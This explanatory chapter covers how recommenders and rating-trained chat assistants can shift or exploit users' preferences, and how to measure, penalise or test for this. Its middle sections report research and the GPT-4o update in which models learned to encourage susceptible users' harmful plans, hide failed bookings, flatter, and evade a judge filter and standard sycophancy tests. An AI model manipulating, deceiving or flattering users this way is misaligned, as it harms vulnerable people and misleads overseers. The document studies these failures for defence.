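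Showing a left-wing user right-wing items first can increase total clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing item raises a strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing items by 3 percentage points. Showing this user 30 left-wing items would produce 12 clicks on average. Showing 10 right-wing items first would produce 1 click from those and 14 from the 20 left-wing items that follow, or 15 in total. In a session of only 10 recommendations, showing any right-wing items would lower the total.

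The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find such a strategy where one exists. The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, so it is not evidence that real feeds polarise people. The gain was also modest, since a crude alternative that made random recommendations for the first third of the session and then kept to the source with the best record earned similar totals. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a safer one did about as well. The similar totals could also mean that a company would lose little by ruling the strategy out.

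Under one definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations could not affect users' later preferences. Researchers can test for this in a simulation, but the definition also covers welcome changes. For example, a music service would be tampering if it learned to play easy jazz first because listeners would then enjoy harder pieces and play them.

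Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest building a recommender from several models, each representing a different group, such as users, creators or society. All of the models would plan ahead except the one that represents users. This would remove the direct reward for making users click more later. But a model that represents creators could still increase its reward by shifting users' tastes towards those creators' work.

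### Penalising preference shift

A designer who wants to keep a long horizon can subtract a penalty for changing people:

score = engagement − *w* × preference shift,

where *w* is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a company is choosing between three policies.

| Policy | Engagement | Shift | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 5 | Score if *w* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
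| Second | 12 | 0.2 | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Third | 15 | 0.9 | 15 | 10.5 | −3 |

The third policy scores highest if the weight is below about 4.3, the second if it is between 4.3 and 10, and the first if it is above 10.

Behavioural data cannot determine the weight. The company can use logs to measure how much engagement a policy produces and perhaps how far it shifts people, but the weight represents how much engagement is worth giving up to avoid a given shift. The company could ask its users, but those the feed has already changed may object less to the change than they would have beforehand.

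To apply a penalty before release, the company also has to predict how much a new policy would change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* with a model trained on records of what a service showed people and what they chose. The model estimates a person's current preferences from their history. It then predicts their choices by assuming that people usually choose items they value highly but sometimes choose others. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices.

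The researchers predict how a person's preferences would change over time under a policy that nobody has used yet. They let the policy pick a list of items, use the model to simulate the person's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat.

They compare this path with two baselines. One keeps the person's initial preferences fixed. The other is the path those preferences would take if the service recommended items at random. They use the random feed to approximate how preferences would develop if people could see and process all the available content themselves, which nobody can observe.

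Their measure of distance is the value of the chosen items to the person as they are now, minus the value of the same items to the person they would have been on the baseline path. If the news reader now rates a clip at 8 but would otherwise have rated it at 3, each such clip she watches adds 5 to the distance. But each hour of mathematics adds just as much for the student, so a tutoring program would be penalized for its success as heavily as the app is for its clips.

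### What the penalty did in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because checking the estimates requires knowing users' true preferences. These users gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy with what they expected the feed to show, as in Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences. The researchers also made users' choices more predictable under some preferences than others, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting users toward the preferences that made them more predictable.

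The researchers trained recommenders to optimise for either immediate or long-term results, with and without the penalty. The penalised versions maximised the sum of the chosen items' values under three sets of preferences: the user's current preferences, the user's initial preferences, and those the user would have had with a random feed. This sum ranks policies the same way as engagement minus a third of the distance from each of the two baselines, the initial and random-feed preferences.

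| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by pushing users' preferences towards a single region. The items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. The recommender that counted only immediate results also pushed users in that direction, but less strongly. With a random feed, users' preferences drifted the opposite way and remained more varied.

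Adding the penalty to the long-horizon recommender made the chosen items much more valuable by both baselines. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30%. The items were also worth more under users' initial preferences than under their current ones, so the "distance" from the initial preferences was negative and raised the score. The measure can therefore reward a policy for serving a person's old tastes better than their present ones, which is different from leaving the person unchanged. The researchers say that other distance measures could easily replace it.

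The recommenders in the table trained on the simulated users themselves, and the researchers scored them using the users' true preferences. A company would have only a learned model of its users, so the researchers also trained recommenders on such a model. The penalised long-horizon recommender still did far better, as its three true scores added up to 15.5, against 3.4 for the unpenalised one.

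The learned model was less reliable for judging a single policy. It estimated that items chosen under the table's unpenalised long-horizon recommender would be worth 2.05 to users who had developed under a random feed, but their true value was −1.09. The model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, so a company could have used it to choose between the two, but not to decide whether the unpenalised one was acceptable.

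Real logs present further difficulties. If autoplay keeps someone watching and the assumed choice rule ignores autoplay, the model may wrongly count inertia as preference. In the simulation, the estimates remained fairly accurate when the researchers used a somewhat wrong rule, and poor predictions of users' choices helped to reveal the error. But the simulation's training data came from a mixture of policies. A company that has always ranked by engagement has little evidence of how its users would develop under a random feed, so the model's predictions for that feed would be guesses.

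The random feed is also a questionable baseline. It reflects the catalogue, so if half the videos promote gambling, half the recommendations will too. The company would then treat as natural any interest in gambling that this feed created. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a company investigate large departures from their baselines. They do not claim that every departure is harmful, and they accept that a penalty will sometimes count against a harmless policy.

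### Ignoring gains that come from changing the person

A penalty gives the system a reason to keep people close to the baseline. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead propose giving the system no credit for any reward it obtains by changing people. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

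A feed's choice of items can affect the number of clicks by two routes. The direct route is through what appears on the screen. The indirect route is through the viewer's preferences, which the feed can change partly because people's tastes respond to what they see. Ordinary training counts clicks from both routes. A path-specific objective excludes any effect of the feed's choice or the screen on preferences, so only clicks from the direct route can affect the score.

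To do this, the designer picks a default action and scores each possible action *a* by

the reward from *a* if the person's preferences developed as they would under the default action.

Suppose a feed of clips would get 10 clicks, 4 of them because the viewer's taste for clips grows, and a feed of articles would get 7 clicks without changing any tastes. Ordinary training favours the clips by 10 to 7. With articles as the default, the path-specific objective leaves out the 4 clicks that come from the changed taste, so it favours the articles by 7 to 6.

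The paper illustrates the idea with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking it. Ordinary training teaches the robot to push the person into the river and take the short way. If the designer scores every action as though the person stayed on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the robot goes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way.

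This flexibility helps a feed avoid the lock-in that a fixed model of someone's initial preferences can cause. A feed with a path-specific objective can update its model of the person before each decision, while the objective still excludes any benefit from the changes that decision will cause. However, the updated model also includes any changes the feed accidentally caused earlier.

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set the baseline. The most principled is to simulate how preferences would develop under a trusted default policy. If that is too difficult, the designer can write a rule for how preferences usually change, or assume they stay the same. With any of these methods, the baseline must not depend on the action the system is considering, or the system will again have an incentive to change people.

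Experiments generally cannot supply the numbers the designer needs when effects last more than one step. The designer needs to know how often a viewer would click if they saw a year of clips but developed the tastes of someone who saw a year of articles. No such viewer exists, and an A/B test only compares viewers whose feeds and tastes have developed together. The designer must therefore rely on a simulation and further assumptions.

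### When removing the incentive is not enough

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate but let the recommenders build up loyalty, which made users visit more often. All three ways of setting the baseline slowed the change in interests compared with ordinary population-based training, without noticeably reducing accuracy.

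But users' interests kept changing. The simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations cause some drift, and accurate ones cause more because they show people the same topics repeatedly. This also explains the disappointing results of context swapping, which at first reduced drift by slowing learning, but eventually made the recommenders more accurate and caused more drift than the other methods.

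Removing an incentive therefore protects people only if the system's side effects are usually harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right places but stays shut if they fumble with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. But they also describe a case where stability fails, in which the content that a user finds most interesting is also the content that would radicalise them. A feed that shows people what interests them will then radicalise them, even if it gets no credit for the change. Removing the incentive doesn't prevent one-step clickbait either, because the misleading headline earns its click directly.

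The method also depends on which parts of a person the designer treats as delicate. Treating loyalty as not delicate seems reasonable if people return because the service is good, but if they return out of habit, the system will still get credit for strengthening that habit.

A tutoring company could use this choice to protect welcome change. It could treat a pupil's liking for mathematics as delicate and their skill as an ordinary goal, so that the program is rewarded for teaching but not for making itself enjoyable. But a pupil who enjoys mathematics will probably practise more and improve faster, and the objective would ignore the part of the improvement that comes through the liking. As with natural-shifts reward, serving the baseline preferences can still change the person, as it does with the reluctant poet.

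### Setting a hard limit

Under a penalty, enough engagement can outweigh any shift. If the third policy in the earlier example produced 50 units of engagement instead of 15, it would easily score highest even with a penalty weight of 20. A rule that no policy may cause a shift above 0.5 would exclude it however much engagement it produced.

Kanwal and Tran propose such a rule, which they call bounded influence, as one of several conditions on how a system may affect people. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at step *t* between a person's average preferences under the system and their average preferences under a baseline policy. The average is over the different ways that events might turn out. A policy is acceptable only if

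Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step, and the sum of Δ(*t*) over all steps ≤ *B*,

where δ is the cap and *B* is the total budget for influence.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline. If the cap is 0.5, a feed can move someone by 0.5 in the first week and keep them there, while a feed that moves them by 0.1 a week breaks the cap in the sixth week, even though it changes them more gradually. To limit speed, a designer would have to cap how much the distance can grow from one step to the next.

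A lasting change uses more of the budget than a temporary one of the same size. If a feed moves someone by 0.1 and they stay there, the change uses 0.1 of the budget every week, so a budget of 5 runs out after 50 weeks. That may be suitable for an obsession, but the budget also limits good changes that last, such as a new love of reading.

Taking averages before measuring the distance can hide large changes. Suppose a feed is equally likely to push a person one unit to the political left or one unit to the right. Their average position does not move, so the distance is zero and the feed passes both tests, although it is certain to change the person's politics. A designer could avoid this by measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging.

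The rule also requires estimates of preferences that nobody can observe directly. When such estimates are unavailable, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would do in the same fixed situation under each policy. This requires fewer assumptions, but it could count a new habit or a strategic click as a change of taste. They also distinguish the items an algorithm selects from the way designers present them. Both can change people, so a company that measured only the effect of its ranking would miss the effect of autoplay.

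When a change is welcome, they suggest choosing a baseline that already includes it. An educational program could use a human tutor as its baseline. If a good tutor would have led the pupil to enjoy mathematics, a program that does the same has not moved the pupil away from the baseline. But a program could exceed the limit by inspiring the pupil much more than the tutor would have, or by boring them.

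Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance, the cap and the budget for others to choose, and they report no experiments. They think systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements, so a tool that someone uses once may not need such limits. They also acknowledge that comparing people with how they would develop without intervention is inadequate when that path is harmful. If someone's gambling is getting steadily worse, an app that helps them stop may exceed the limit, while one that leaves them alone will stay within it.

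## Assistants trained on their users' ratings

By the time a user gives a chat assistant's answer a thumbs-up, the answer has already influenced them. The assistant also writes each answer for that user, often with access to what they have said about their worries and opinions. Unlike a feed, which can only choose among existing videos, an assistant can word its advice in whatever way the user will like best.

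### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The scores often come from paid annotators who compare two answers to the same question. Users of a finished product usually rate one answer at a time, so their ratings are unpaired. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method designed for unpaired ratings. It treats each thumbs-up as an example to imitate and each thumbs-down as one to avoid.

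Like clicks, users' ratings are cheap to collect and can help a system adapt to different people. But a model normally has no personal information about a paid annotator, so training on annotators' ratings can exploit only the weaknesses they share on average. A user may have just described their own weaknesses in the conversation, and training on users' ratings can teach the model to exploit them.

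### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. Other language models simulated its users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They updated the model on both, then repeated the process with the new version until the ratings stopped rising.

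| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling, drugs or theft | Supporting the temptation | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Not mentioning the error | To report a successful booking, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip |
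| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user going ahead, because they then enjoy it and rate later replies more highly | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics: the user's question reveals their views | Agreeing | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model praised the plan as clever. Before training, the model had behaved well in most conversations, though it gave some bad advice and often agreed with users' political views. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training.

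The problem arose even though training used a short horizon, counting the ratings of only one or two replies at a time. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

Few real therapy users would reward bad advice, so the researchers next made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Each simulated user had a short description, which made the susceptible ones sound trusting or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

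An example with invented ratings shows why training would favour a model that encourages only susceptible users. Suppose these users rate encouragement at 9 and honest advice at 3, while other users rate encouragement at 2 and honest advice at 8. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that always gives honest advice averages 7.90, and one that always encourages averages 2.14. A model that encourages only the susceptible users and gives everyone else honest advice averages 8.02. As long as the model can tell the two groups apart, targeting raises the average however small the susceptible group is, although the gain is slight when the group is small.

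The model could identify susceptible users even when their descriptions didn't say they were gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the two groups' descriptions differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned to target those who liked red. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to work out who was susceptible from the rest of the conversation. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users. With the invented ratings above, encouragement earns a higher expected rating whenever the model's estimate that a user is susceptible exceeds 50%, so we should expect some errors of this kind.

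### Safety data, judges and standard tests

The researchers tried to prevent this behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. They may have taught the model to refuse harmful requests in general, but the ratings still rewarded it for making exceptions.

They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before each update. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

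The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking. The judge missed many of these replies even though it was given the error message and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. This is perhaps because asking whether someone really wants to visit New York in bad weather can look like ordinary helpfulness.

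Standard tests also failed to detect much of the harm. The researchers ran a test for toxic language and two for sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. One sycophancy test measures whether the model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another. The other measures whether the model praises a poem, argument or piece of mathematics more when the user says they like it. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every simulated user was susceptible. When only 2% were, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

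None of these tests involved a dependent person asking for permission to gamble, so they could not trigger the behaviour the model had learned. Adding safety data improved the test scores without removing the harmful therapy advice, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

These experiments show that training can produce bad behaviour under conditions that favour it, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products. All the ratings were simulated, and they rewarded bad behaviour by design. The booking tool always failed, and users who took up a harmful habit always enjoyed it at first. The main model was small even by the standards of 2024, though the same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the main model.

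Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to give such ratings, and the 2% result supports this. They also cite an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about whether answers were correct. But a model would have to recognise the real minority from what its members write, and they would have to rate often enough to influence training.

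### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

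In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

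Changes that pass separate tests could still fail together. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 8 and a flattering one at 5, while each of two new signals scores the candid answer at 5 and the flattering one at 9. If only one new signal is added, with a quarter of the total weight, the candid answer wins by 7.25 to 6. If both are added with a quarter each, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5.

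OpenAI's tests before release had looked good overall, and an A/B test suggested that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's researchers were studying problems related to sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. Forced to choose, the company put the users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts.

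The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If users rate flattering answers more highly, this will bias both the training and the test towards flattery.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results for the same update without the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the failure. Unlike the simulated failures, this one was broad enough for the company to notice within days. An update that flattered only 2% of users might have stayed in place for much longer.

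### What flattering replies do to the people who rate them

High ratings for flattery matter more if flattery does more than please people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both the ratings and the effects of flattery in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one of their experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. According to a preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the assistant was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as the opposite.

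People who talked to the flattering version rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. They were also more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Training on their ratings would therefore have favoured the version that made them less willing to make amends.

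Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, used written dilemmas in which Reddit readers had judged the main character to be in the wrong. The effects on judgement were larger. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dilemma, and 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. A warmer tone made no detectable difference to the effects on judgement. When people believed that a reply came from an AI system, they trusted it less, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling replies "written by AI" is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

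It is less clear whether the flattery left people worse off. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiment also compared the flattering assistant with one that disapproved of participants, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

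In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral assistant, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In their largest study, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

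The flattering assistant made people feel better after each conversation than the neutral one did, and they found it more helpful. By the end, its users were almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for users of the neutral assistant. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people.

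These effects are small, and the researchers had registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory. They found no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well people felt others understood them. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering assistant did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with a neutral assistant did. Some of the change in judgement that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from their disapproving assistant, though the two teams asked different questions.

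After withdrawing its update, OpenAI proposed giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people tired of flattery, but in the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood by the flattering assistant, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Participants' other ratings of it stayed level or declined slightly, and remained above those of the neutral assistant. Three weeks may be too short for regret to appear. Still, a company that asked users the same question later could get the same misleading answer.

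Letting people choose their own style of assistant would not avoid the problem either. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. Choosing the flattering assistant may be right for someone who wants comfort after a bad day, but the choice is weaker evidence of benefit when the person needs to find out whether they have made a mistake.

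### Checking a later model from outside

OpenAI also promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results looked good. Outsiders can check part of the result by testing the models. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a later and smaller OpenAI model, with four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one asked for mild flattery, one asked for strong flattery, and the last added nothing, to show the model's default behaviour.

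| Instructions | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Told both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault | Discussions after which people changed their opinion rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 19.4% | 36.1% |
| None | 59.6% | 24.6% | 37.7% |
| Mild flattery | 44.7% | 40.7% | 35.7% |
| Strong flattery | 8.7% | 62.7% | 38.9% |

By default, the model still often agreed with users. On one set of two-option questions, it chose the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, while a model that didn't favour the user's view would average about 50%. All four versions did about equally well on general knowledge questions when nobody challenged their answers, so the differences under challenge came from changing their answers rather than from gaps in knowledge.

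This shows that considerable sycophancy remained in at least one later model, but it does not establish whether OpenAI's changes worked. Naveed and Fain did not run the same tests on an earlier model, and a small model without ChatGPT's standing instructions may behave differently from the product.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. People rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default, and their trust in it at 3.73, compared with 4.26. The two flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the default. Users may therefore rate an assistant lower for disagreeing with them without rating it higher for flattering them more than the default does.

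The higher ratings did not come with any measured benefit. In a second study, 198 people each used one of the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. In the policy discussions, people changed their opinions about equally often with every version. They lost confidence in their opinions more often with the accuracy-first version (after 13.9% of discussions) than with the default (3.6%), though the evidence for this was weaker. A company that counted lost confidence as a failure would be assuming that its users' confidence had been justified.

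People may have given the low ratings more because of the assistant's tone than its honesty. The instructions changed its warmth and its willingness to disagree at the same time, and the researchers measured accuracy on different tasks from the ones people rated. If tone explains most of the gap, a developer could train an assistant to disagree more kindly and lose little approval. If people dislike the disagreement itself, getting high ratings will still conflict with accuracy even when the assistant is polite.

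### Manipulation without a plan

Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger (2023) compare how accounts of manipulation treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The same behaviour can count as manipulation under one account but not another. An example is a booking assistant that, after a failed booking, asks whether the user really wants to go to New York in this weather.

The system has a clear incentive to manipulate users, because they gave low ratings to replies that mentioned the error, and a user who gives up on the trip has no reason to ask about the booking. This makes the objective risky, but it doesn't show that the system has manipulated anyone.

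Covertness is also clear in the booking case, because the user cannot see that the booking failed and the assistant does not mention it. Flattery in the therapy setting is harder to classify, because the user can read every word of it but does not know that the assistant would have given a more independent person the opposite advice.

Whether the user is harmed depends on the person. Someone who would have had a miserable weekend in the rain may be better off at home, so an account that requires harm might excuse the assistant in that case. But the assistant would still have bypassed the user's judgement by withholding the fact they most needed, that they could try booking elsewhere.

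Intent is the hardest to establish. Williams and colleagues asked one of their trained therapy models to write out its reasoning before replying. The text almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to deceive users for their own benefit. The researchers warn that such text may not reflect the process that produced the reply. Although it looks like a plan, it could be a justification that training rewarded along with the advice.

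Under a weaker, purely behavioural definition, a system intends an effect if it adjusts what it does to produce that effect. The therapy models partly meet this definition, since they encouraged only the users who would reward encouragement. But a fixed association between certain cues and certain replies would produce the same pattern, and the model that targeted people who liked red may have had only such an association.

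A system can manipulate people without having a plan, unless manipulation is defined as requiring one. Suppose a call centre gives its staff slightly different scripts and each month keeps those with the best customer ratings. After a year, this selection may have produced a script that misleads callers about refunds, although no one wrote it for that purpose and the staff believe what it says. Training an assistant on its users' ratings selects replies in a similar way.

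An account of deception that requires intent is less useful for choosing an objective, because the user loses the same information whether or not the model intended to hide it. Such an account may still be right for deciding whom to blame.

Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming". They avoid the word "tampering", which they think better suits deeper and more lasting changes, such as to a person's values. The booking assistant only has to leave users with a false belief, without changing their taste for travel, so a penalty on preference shift might never apply. In this case, a simpler remedy would be to show users the tool's error message before they rate the reply, so that hiding the error no longer earns a better rating.

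## Testing the objective before and after release

Before OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, it ran an A/B test that relied partly on users' ratings, a kind of evidence also used to train the model. A test of an objective needs some evidence not used in training, and someone needs to say beforehand what result would count as bad. A designer or an outside auditor could follow these steps.

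| Step | What to do | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Name an outcome the system does not train on | It falls by more than the limit set in advance |
| Before release | Simulate users whose preferences can move, then freeze those preferences | Most of the gain disappears, and users' initial preferences rate the new items poorly |
| After release | Keep a random group on the old system for months | Engagement rises while the named outcome falls |
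| After release | Ask both groups to judge both systems | Each group favours the one it was given |
| After release | Take the system away for a time | People value it less after the break |
| After release | Offer people limits on their own use | Limits cut use more under the new system than under the old one |
| After release | Survey the people who left | Their losses outweigh the gains of those who stayed |
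| Throughout | Look at the worst-off users separately | A small group loses a great deal |

### Before release

The outcome should be close to what the objective is meant to stand for. For the news app, it might be how well readers can follow a demanding article, and for a lender, whether borrowers are behind on their other bills a year later. The team writes down how and when it will measure the outcome, and how much worse the outcome would have to get to stop the release. If nobody can name that threshold, the test cannot fail and is not worth running.

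Naming the outcome in advance matters because a company that measures enough things will usually find one that seems to have improved. If it tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. The company also has to keep the outcome out of later tuning. If it keeps whichever version has the best reading scores each quarter, reading scores have become part of the objective, and the company needs a new test.

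The team then runs the system on simulated users. Nobody knows exactly how real preferences respond to a feed, so the team should simulate several kinds of user: those whose tastes stay fixed, those who grow fonder of what they see, those who tire of it, and a small minority who are easily hooked. It should also rerun each simulation with everyone's preferences frozen. If a new objective raises viewing by 12% when preferences can change and by 3% when they can't, three quarters of the gain comes from changing users' preferences. That isn't necessarily bad, since a good tutoring program might show the same pattern. The team should therefore also check how much users would value what they end up watching if they judged it by their initial preferences.

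A simulation like this can give good grounds for rejecting an objective. It cannot clear one, because the designer invented the users.

### Harm in a simulated city

A simulation lets a researcher run the same day again without the system, which real logs do not allow. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* uses this to find out which people a recommender harms. Its 250 synthetic travellers live in a grid-shaped city and choose a leisure outing after work, sometimes following a recommendation. The paper measures welfare by net utility, the enjoyment of the outing minus the cost of getting there. The recommender learns from the travellers' feedback for 59 days, and the researchers evaluate it on the sixtieth.

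The standard recommender ranks places by such things as ratings, popularity and distance. The researchers added two filters, each of which can leave the traveller without a recommendation. The first suggests an outing only if the chance that it is worth the journey is at least α. The system estimates that chance as

Φ((*V* − *C*)/σ),

where *V* is the expected enjoyment, *C* is the expected cost of travel, σ is the system's uncertainty about this traveller, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. In the simulation σ is 1 after one piece of feedback and 0.5 after four. If *V* exceeds *C* by 0.2, the chance is 58% for the first traveller and 66% for the second. With α at 0.6, the system stays silent for the newcomer and makes the suggestion to the other. With α at 0.3, it would make the suggestion to both, and would even suggest some outings that it expects to be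 slightly worse than staying at home.

The second filter limits regret. It drops any outing that the system expects to fall too far short of the best one available.

| Recommender | Average net utility | Worse off than without it | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | | |
| Standard | 0.089 | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| First filter, α = 0.3 | 0.214 | 31.4% | 50.4% |
| First filter, α = 0.6 | 0.231 | 32.2% | 51.0% |
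| Regret filter | 0.242 | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 27.8% | 53.4% |

The standard recommender would pass an ordinary test because it raises the average, yet it leaves nearly as many travellers worse off as better off. Those who already chose the option with the highest expected utility for themselves are worse off on average. The filters help, though less than the paper's text claims. The text says they cut the share of people harmed by roughly 30% and close about two thirds of the gap between the standard recommender and perfect knowledge, but the paper's tables imply a 21% cut and, for the best filter, just over half of the gap.

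Even a recommender with perfect knowledge of preferences leaves more than a quarter of travellers worse off, partly because it ignores traffic. So some of the harm in every row is not caused by misjudging what people like.

A filter that is too strict also does harm, because it withholds good suggestions. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, there is a single best level of strictness. In the simulation, the first filter had two peaks, at 0.3 and 0.6, but the difference between them was smaller than the variation between runs. At 0.9 and above, the system recommended nothing.

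The paper describes no change in the travellers' tastes, so a company would have to add such changes before relying on a similar test. The comparison with people's own choices would also become less useful over time, because after a year of recommendations, what someone would have picked alone may reflect tastes the system has shaped.

### Keeping some people on the old system

Many A/B tests end once the new version has outperformed the old one. A company that wants to know how the new version affects people should keep the same randomly chosen group, perhaps 5% of users, on the old version for six months or more. It should also keep data from users of the new version out of the old version's training. If both versions retrain on everyone's clicks, the new one will gradually influence what the old one shows, and the two groups will become more alike for reasons unrelated to either design.

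Suppose the groups have used feeds A and B for six months, and the company then asks each group to rate both. We can call this a cross-judgement test. These two sets of answers are invented.

| | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| First case: users of A | 7 | 5 |
| First case: users of B | 4 | 7 |
| Second case: users of A | 6 | 7 |
| Second case: users of B | 4 | 8 |

An ordinary survey asks people only about the feed they have. In the first case, each group would give its feed a 7, and the company would report a tie. In the full answers, users of A prefer A by 2 points, and users of B prefer B by 3. Because the company assigned the feeds at random, the two groups should have given similar answers at the start, so the feeds probably caused the disagreement.

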